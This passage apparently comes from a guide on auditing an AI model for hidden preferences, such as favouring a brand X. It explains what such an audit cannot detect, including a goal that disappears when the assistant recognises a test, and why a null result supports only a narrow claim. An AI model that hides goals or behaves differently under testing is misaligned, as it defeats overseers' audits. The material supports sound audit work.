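| Goals that would have gone unseen | Any preference that the previous version has to the same degree; one worth less than about 5 points; one limited to other products, other languages or rare prompts; one for a brand other than X or Y; one that disappears when the assistant recognises a test. |

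Auditors will find the last item hardest to write, because they can't list goals that nobody has imagined. They can still derive much of it from the other three. The comparison determines which shared goals the audit could not have detected. The number and choice of prompts determine how strong or common a goal had to be for the audit to detect it, and the hypotheses determine which differences the auditors looked for.

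If this audit finds nothing, the auditor can report that the assistant's rate of recommending X is not 10 points higher than its predecessor's on ordinary questions about kettles and toasters. The 960 answers don't support the much broader claim that the assistant has no hidden preference.
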